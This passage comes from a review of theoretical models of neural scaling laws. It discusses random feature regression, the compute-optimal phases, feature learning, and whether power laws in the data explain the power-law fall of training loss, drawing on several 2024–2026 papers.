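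*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) adds a weight penalty and random noise in the updates. Its equations separate the test loss into the average error in each direction, which falls as the student learns, and the fluctuations around that average, which grow with time. The test loss is lowest at an intermediate stopping time, which the theory relates to the spectral exponent and the strength of the penalty. The finite dataset also makes each direction's progress depend on its own past, which slows learning. However, the student has access to all of the teacher's features, so the theory has no separate model size and cannot be used to decide how to divide a computing budget.

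### Capacity, distortion and noise

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch instead of the whole dataset, so the gradient is noisy. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, for the set-up that they credit to the 2022 paper. They used one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which draws fresh samples at every step. Two exponents describe the problem, one for how fast the data's variance decays and one for how fast the teacher's weights decay. These amount to α and β as defined above.

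For positive α, the value of β decides which of three phases applies.

If β is below 1/2 (Phase Ia), capacity is the constraint. The loss is the sum of the size term and the time term from the previous calculation, and gradient noise does not affect the exponents. The best strategy is to choose the model's size so that it has learned nearly all it can represent just as the budget runs out. The 2022 teacher, with β = 0, is in this phase for every positive α, and Paquette and colleagues' formulas give the same exponents for it as the dynamical model.

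In Phase II, where β lies between 1/2 and (1+α)/2, the random features spread a small part of each leading direction over many of the student's faint directions, where the student learns it slowly. This distortion adds a term proportional to N^(−1) t^(−α/(1+α)) to the loss. Longer training can reduce this term, but once it dominates, a larger model is always the better use of computation.

In Phase III, where β is above (1+α)/2, the teacher's weights fall off so quickly that plain gradient descent would learn the task very fast. Gradient noise then determines the loss, which falls as t^(−(1+2α)/(1+α)) until distortion dominates. A different algorithm could improve the exponents in this phase.

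With α = 1, the three phases give quite different advice:

| Teacher's β | Phase | What limits the loss | Best N | Best t | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in 2022) | Ia | capacity | C^0.33 | C^0.67 | C^−0.33 |
| 0.75 | II | distortion | C^0.43 | C^0.57 | C^−0.71 |
| 1.5 | III | noise, then distortion | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | C^−0.75 |

The remaining phases require a negative α, which means the spectrum decays so slowly that the total variance grows without limit as latent directions are added.

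Paquette and colleagues point out that N grows as C^(1/2) throughout Phase III and in two of the phases with negative α, and they regard this as theoretical confirmation of the Chinchilla rule. Phase III is weak support for the rule because it requires a teacher concentrated on the leading directions, and the CIFAR-5M labels are at the opposite extreme. A language spectrum with α near zero would be a better reason to expect an almost equal split.

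The simulations matched the theory well. On the boundary between Phases II and III, with models of 200 to 12,800 parameters, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.648, close to the predicted 0.643. But in other cases the measured exponents were still drifting at the largest scale reachable in a day on one A100 GPU. If exponents drift this long in a model with exact power laws built in, an exponent fitted to a few real training runs may not hold at much larger scales.

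### When the features learn too

All these students have fixed features. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) studies what changes when the features adapt. Gradient descent adjusts the mixing matrix as well as the weights on top of it, so the student becomes a two-layer linear network. One parameter sets how fast the features change, and when it is zero, the model reduces to the random feature model.

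"How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws" classifies tasks as hard, easy or super-easy by how well the network's initial features can represent them. These classes correspond to Phases Ia, II and III. For easy and super-easy tasks, feature learning can lower the loss by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponents. For hard tasks, it raises the exponent for training time from s, its value with fixed features, to 2s/(1+s), which is nearly double when s is small.

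Representing the teacher exactly in a hard task would take infinitely large weights on the initial features, so the weights keep growing as the student learns fainter directions. The features grow with them, which produces larger gradients and speeds up learning. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the growing features make the effective training time t^(2−χ) instead of t. The loss is then t^(−s(2−χ)), and setting this equal to t^(−χ) gives χ = 2s/(1+s). In an easy task the weights settle at a finite size, and the acceleration stops.

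The 2022 teacher is hard for every positive α. At α = 1, the exponents are as follows:

| Quantity | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against model size | N^−1 | N^−1 |
| Loss against time | t^−1/2 | t^−2/3 |
| Loss against compute | C^−1/3 | C^−2/5 |
| Best model size | C^1/3 | C^2/5 |

Feature learning improves scaling with compute less than scaling with training time because it does not change the limit set by model size. This limit is partly a modelling choice. Bordelon and colleagues let the student stretch or shrink its initial features but not leave the space they span, because otherwise a model with a single feature could fit the whole teacher. Their result therefore does not show that feature learning leaves the size exponent of a real network unchanged.

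The predictions were tested on four-layer nonlinear networks that learned functions on a circle, whose difficulty could be set exactly. The measured exponents agreed closely with the theory for both hard and easy functions. The theory also predicted the results well on MNIST-1M, a set of a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss first followed the predicted law and then fell faster, so those networks must be doing something more than rescaling their initial features. For the CIFAR-5M task of the earlier paper, the new formula would raise the compute exponent from 0.05 to about 0.07. The theory and experiments use squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, while language models use cross-entropy and adaptive optimizers.

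Maloney and colleagues' suggestion that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws holds only in a narrow sense. Random features can produce power laws in size, data, time and compute, but on hard tasks they give the wrong exponents for time and compute. Hard tasks include the one in the 2022 model and, judging by the image data, most realistic ones.

Training may also alter the spectrum that all these models take as given. In 2022, Maloney and colleagues found that a random ReLU layer slightly lowered α, but they did not identify the cause. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved that a random layer with a polynomial nonlinearity preserves the exponent of Gaussian data up to logarithmic factors. Such a layer can also extend the power law well past the number of inputs, as the ReLU layer did in the 2022 experiments. Over a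 limited range, the logarithmic factors lower the fitted exponent by 0.14 to 0.25 in their examples, making the spectrum look flatter than it is. This effect could explain the drop that Maloney and colleagues saw, although the proof does not cover ReLU.

In trained networks, the fitted α drifted the other way. For CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 0.35 at the input to between 0.40 and 0.53 in the last layer of three networks. In the formulas above, the effect of a steeper spectrum on the time exponent depends on the teacher. With β = 0, a steeper spectrum speeds up learning because less of the label lies in faint directions. If the label's spread over directions stays the same, a steeper spectrum slows learning because the faint directions take longer to reach.

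## How was the model received, and does newer evidence support it?

Maloney and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 30 October 2022, in a single version. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. In October 2025, the bibliography page *Daniel A. Roberts* gave venues for several of Roberts's other papers but listed this one only as a preprint.

The model's calculation has held up well, but researchers now dispute the view that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. Some later researchers treat the model as a solvable problem to extend, while others cite it as an example of that view. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) calls this the "mainstream view" and argues against it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review for physicists, calls it "a leading hypothesis" but warns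 that scaling exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data.

### Solving the model with a ridge

Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, extended the 2022 solution from the ridgeless limit to every value of the ridge. For a power-law spectrum and very large M, the solution is equivalent to

L = L₀ · NT / ( z^α [ (1+α)NT − α(N+T)z − (1−α)z² ] ).

Here z is the effective number of directions that the student learns, and a larger ridge makes it smaller. With no ridge, z equals the smaller of N and T, and the expression reduces to the 2022 result.

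The exact solution also provides a check on the formula that Maloney and colleagues fitted for the loss at the best ridge, L₀(1/N + 1/T)^α. The formula is exact at α = 1, where the loss reaches its minimum of L₀(1/N + 1/T) at z = NT/(N+T). For other values of α it is an approximation. At α = 0.5 and N = T, for example, it is about 9 percent too low.

If the training error is a sum over samples, the best ridge parameter grows roughly as min(N, T)^(1−α). At α = 1, a ridge parameter tuned on a small model therefore stays optimal at every scale. Zhang suggests scaling laws for the ridge parameter could help with tuning real models.

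Zhang also showed that the symmetry between features and samples holds at every ridge value. One can write the trained weights using the inverse of either an N-by-N matrix or a T-by-T matrix, and each set of Feynman diagrams maps onto another when one swaps these matrices.

In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) used random matrix theory to reach similar results without relying on the 2022 calculation. The covariance measured from a finite sample differs from the data's true covariance. On average, this has the same effect on regression as keeping the true covariance and increasing the ridge, which is the penalty on the student's weights. Random features increase the ridge further, so even a student trained without a ridge behaves as if it had one. In the 2022 model with N below T, this effective ridge is Δ(N)/N.

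Atanasov and colleagues object to calling resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling separate regimes because both occur at once, the first for the scarce resource and the second for the abundant one. They define a regime by the details of the data and the model that determine the exponent for the scarce resource. In one such regime, random variation between sets of features limits the student even when it has many more features than samples, so adding data helps less than expected long before T reaches N. They also found that the exponent for the abundant resource can differ from 1 if the random mixing weights are themselves structured.

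### Does the power law survive a nonlinearity?

Maloney and colleagues showed only in simulations that a power-law spectrum remains a power law after passing through a nonlinear layer. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, by Paquette and colleagues, gives a theorem for when this happens with polynomial nonlinearities.

Their theorem concerns Gaussian data with v coordinates, whose eigenvalues fall as I^−(1+α) for some positive α. A matrix of Gaussian weights mixes the coordinates into d features, and a polynomial of degree p then acts on each feature. For p of 2 or more, v must be at least d^(1/p+ε) for some fixed ε above zero; for p = 1, it must be at least d. Then, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, the I-th eigenvalue of the resulting features is within constant factors of

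( [log(I+1)]^(p−1) / I )^(1+α)

for I up to about d/(log d)^(p+1). The remaining eigenvalues follow the same power law up to logarithmic factors.

The condition on v is fairly weak because v coordinates have about v^p products of degree p, and the power law can continue through these products. A quadratic layer can therefore extend a power law from v inputs to nearly v² features. The proof covers only one layer of this kind, but in simulations Paquette and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images and Gaussian data with the same covariance had spectra within a few percent of each other after a random ReLU layer.

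This supports the 2022 assumption about the spectrum. But that year's failed ReLU test showed that features can have a long spectrum without retaining the information needed to predict the labels.

### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) challenge the mainstream view most directly in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They generated a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges by linking each pair of nodes with the same small probability. A walker moved from node to node, choosing uniformly among the neighbours at each step. Two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, with each node treated as a token. No power law describes the node frequencies, the step probabilities or the spectrum of the graph.

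The loss still fell as a power law in both model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each curve with a power law plus a constant and with an exponential plus a constant. The power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. This rules out an exponential, but not every other curve with a similar bend.

The power law in data is less surprising than the one in model size. Learning a random walk means estimating a finite table of probabilities, and the excess loss of a learner that counts transitions falls as 1/T, whatever the probabilities are. The 2022 model also gives 1/T scaling when the labels are noisy and N and T both exceed M. The power law in model size is harder for the mainstream view to explain, because a flat spectrum produces no such law in the 2022 model.

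Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. They trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on sequences from a bigram model (which picks each token using only the previous one), text generated by small transformers, and real web text.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform walk on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
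| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The bigram data have roughly power-law frequencies and the random graph does not, but their model-size exponents are almost equal. The exponent falls by nearly half when the data include dependence on earlier tokens. Walks on a graph with power-law connectivity also gave results similar to walks on the uniform random graph. In these experiments, power-law frequencies are neither necessary for a scaling law in model size nor the main influence on its exponent.

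Barkeshli and colleagues mention a possible defense of the mainstream view, though they did not test it. Even if the input has no power law, one could develop in the network's internal activations during training and then drive the loss. If so, the 2022 mathematics might still apply to the trained features, but researchers could no longer predict the exponent by measuring the raw data.

They also acknowledge that their fits depend on the range of sizes included and that the random-graph results needed a careful search over training settings. Small models often fail because training does not find a good solution, even though they are large enough to represent one. The power law in model size might therefore disappear with perfect optimisation.

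### The constant in the fits and the search for M

Leaving out the constant for the unpredictability of text makes a fitted exponent too small. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues used and found that including the constant nearly doubled the exponent. For the Chinchilla data, their fit with a constant gave exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data.

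These larger values make it easier to tell the theories apart. If the exponent for size is 0.35, the 2022 model predicts an exponent of 0.35 for data, while the quanta model predicts 0.26. The refitted data exponent of 0.37 is closer to the 2022 model's prediction, but Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported 0.28, which is closer to the quanta model's. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the exponent for data mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so the measurements are too unstable to show which theory is right.

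The larger exponents also weaken the dynamical model's agreement with the Chinchilla rule. If α is 0.35 instead of 0.083, the best model size grows as C^0.43, which is slower than any of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates.

The constant also makes it hard to measure M from the losses of larger language models, as Maloney and colleagues proposed doing. For fixed M, their correction to the power law only subtracts a constant, L₀/M^α, while the unpredictability of text adds an unknown constant. A fit can determine only the difference between the two. Finding M would require an independent estimate of the entropy of text, or models large enough to show the power law breaking down.

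### Exponents fixed by the architecture

Liu and Gore go further than Barkeshli and colleagues. They argue that in current language models the exponents do not depend on the details of the data at all. Their formula for the loss is

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_∞,

where τ is the training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and L_∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited resources. Data and architecture affect only the coefficients c.

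The first term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, the gradients shrink as a power law during training, and the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3). The second term comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another. Doubling the width halves the resulting error. The explanation for the third term assumes that many layers do similar work and that their errors average out.

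A network has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With the best shape, m and ℓ grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). In single-pass training, the number of tokens is roughly proportional to τ, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. Because the exponents are equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, and the excess loss should fall as C^(−1/6).

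Liu and Gore tested the formula on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they let the time exponent vary for four of these models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker. They estimated two coefficients and L_∞ from only six models, and they acknowledge that the range of sizes is limited. The Chinchilla losses, which cover more shapes, also agreed with the formula after Liu and Gore excluded runs with little training data. A third family, Farseer, agreed with the 1/3 laws for size and data, but its width and depth always grow in proportion, so it doesn't provide a separate test of each term.

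These fits show that the exponents are compatible with 1/3, but not that they are independent of the data, because all three families were trained on large collections of text. Barkeshli and colleagues ran a proper test, which varies the data and keeps the architecture fixed. With the same vocabulary and number of layers, the exponent for size fell from 0.98 on bigram sequences to 0.50 on web text. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory applies only to large, well-trained models with sharply peaked predictions, and that bigram sequences are much less predictable than real text. They present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

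Their account also has a testable practical consequence. If the time exponent is the fundamental one, the number of steps limits training, rather than the amount of unique text, provided the text is large and varied enough. More passes over the same text should then keep lowering the loss.

### Exponents predicted from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, defend the link between data and exponents, but with different statistics from the 2022 model. Their theory covers only the exponent for data and starts from two measurements of a text collection. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they find is roughly as n^(−c). The second is how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the number n of preceding tokens grows,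 which is roughly as n^(−h).

With T training tokens, random sampling produces spurious correlations of size about 1/√T. A model can detect a real correlation only if it is larger than this, which limits the usable context to about

n* = T^(1/(2c)) tokens.

If the model uses all the text within that distance well, its remaining excess loss comes from not using text further back. This excess falls as (n*)^(−h), so the exponent for data is h/(2c). In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, c is 0.88 and h is 0.325. With these values, ten times as much training text lengthens the usable context by a factor of about 3.7 and lowers the excess loss by about 35 percent.

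| Text | c | h | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on TinyStories and WikiText, and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories. The losses closely followed the predicted slopes. The confidence intervals for the measured exponent overlapped the prediction when they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points for TinyStories and all 8 points for WikiText. A more detailed prediction also held, as the loss curves for separate context lengths fell approximately onto a single curve after rescaling by the two exponents.

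This is the best evidence so far that the statistics of real text can determine a scaling exponent, because the prediction uses no parameter fitted to the learning curves. However, the prediction still depends partly on neural networks. Counting long contexts directly is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated h from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that h is a property of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues also rescaled the losses without subtracting a constant, so some of the gap between their exponents and the 0.28 to 0.37 reported for Chinchilla may come from the fitting method. The usable context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, far less than in current language models.

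The result supports only part of the 2022 account. Power laws in the data produce the power law in the loss, but these power laws describe how dependence changes with distance, which the covariance spectrum does not measure. The theory also requires a network that quickly learns to use its available context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect methods with fixed features, like the student in the 2022 model, to fail at this because the number of possible contexts grows so fast.

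Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right at different stages. Early in training, when predictions are spread over many tokens, the exponents would depend on the data, as Cagnetta and colleagues found. Later, when predictions are sharply peaked, the 1/3 law would apply. Following one model on one dataset through both stages would test this.

### Falling loss and capabilities

Even a correct theory of the loss would leave out much of what people want to know about scaling. The random features in the 2022 model are not adapted to the structure of the data. One could imagine synthetic sequences with the same covariance spectrum as English but no grammar or meaning. A large model trained on them might improve as the scaling law predicts without acquiring any ability that people would recognise as intelligent. This limits what one can conclude from the 2022 model but does not refute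 it, because Maloney and colleagues set out to explain the loss.

However, the spectrum alone does not determine the loss curve. Paquette and colleagues showed in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* that, with the same spectrum, the exponents can change with the teacher, and Bordelon and colleagues showed that they can change with feature learning. They can also change with the number of directions that each sample covers. The synthetic sequences might therefore not even reproduce the loss curve of English. Barkeshli and colleagues partially tested this with bigram sequences, which approximately preserve how often each token follows another in real text. The exponent for model size was about twice as large for these sequences as for real text.
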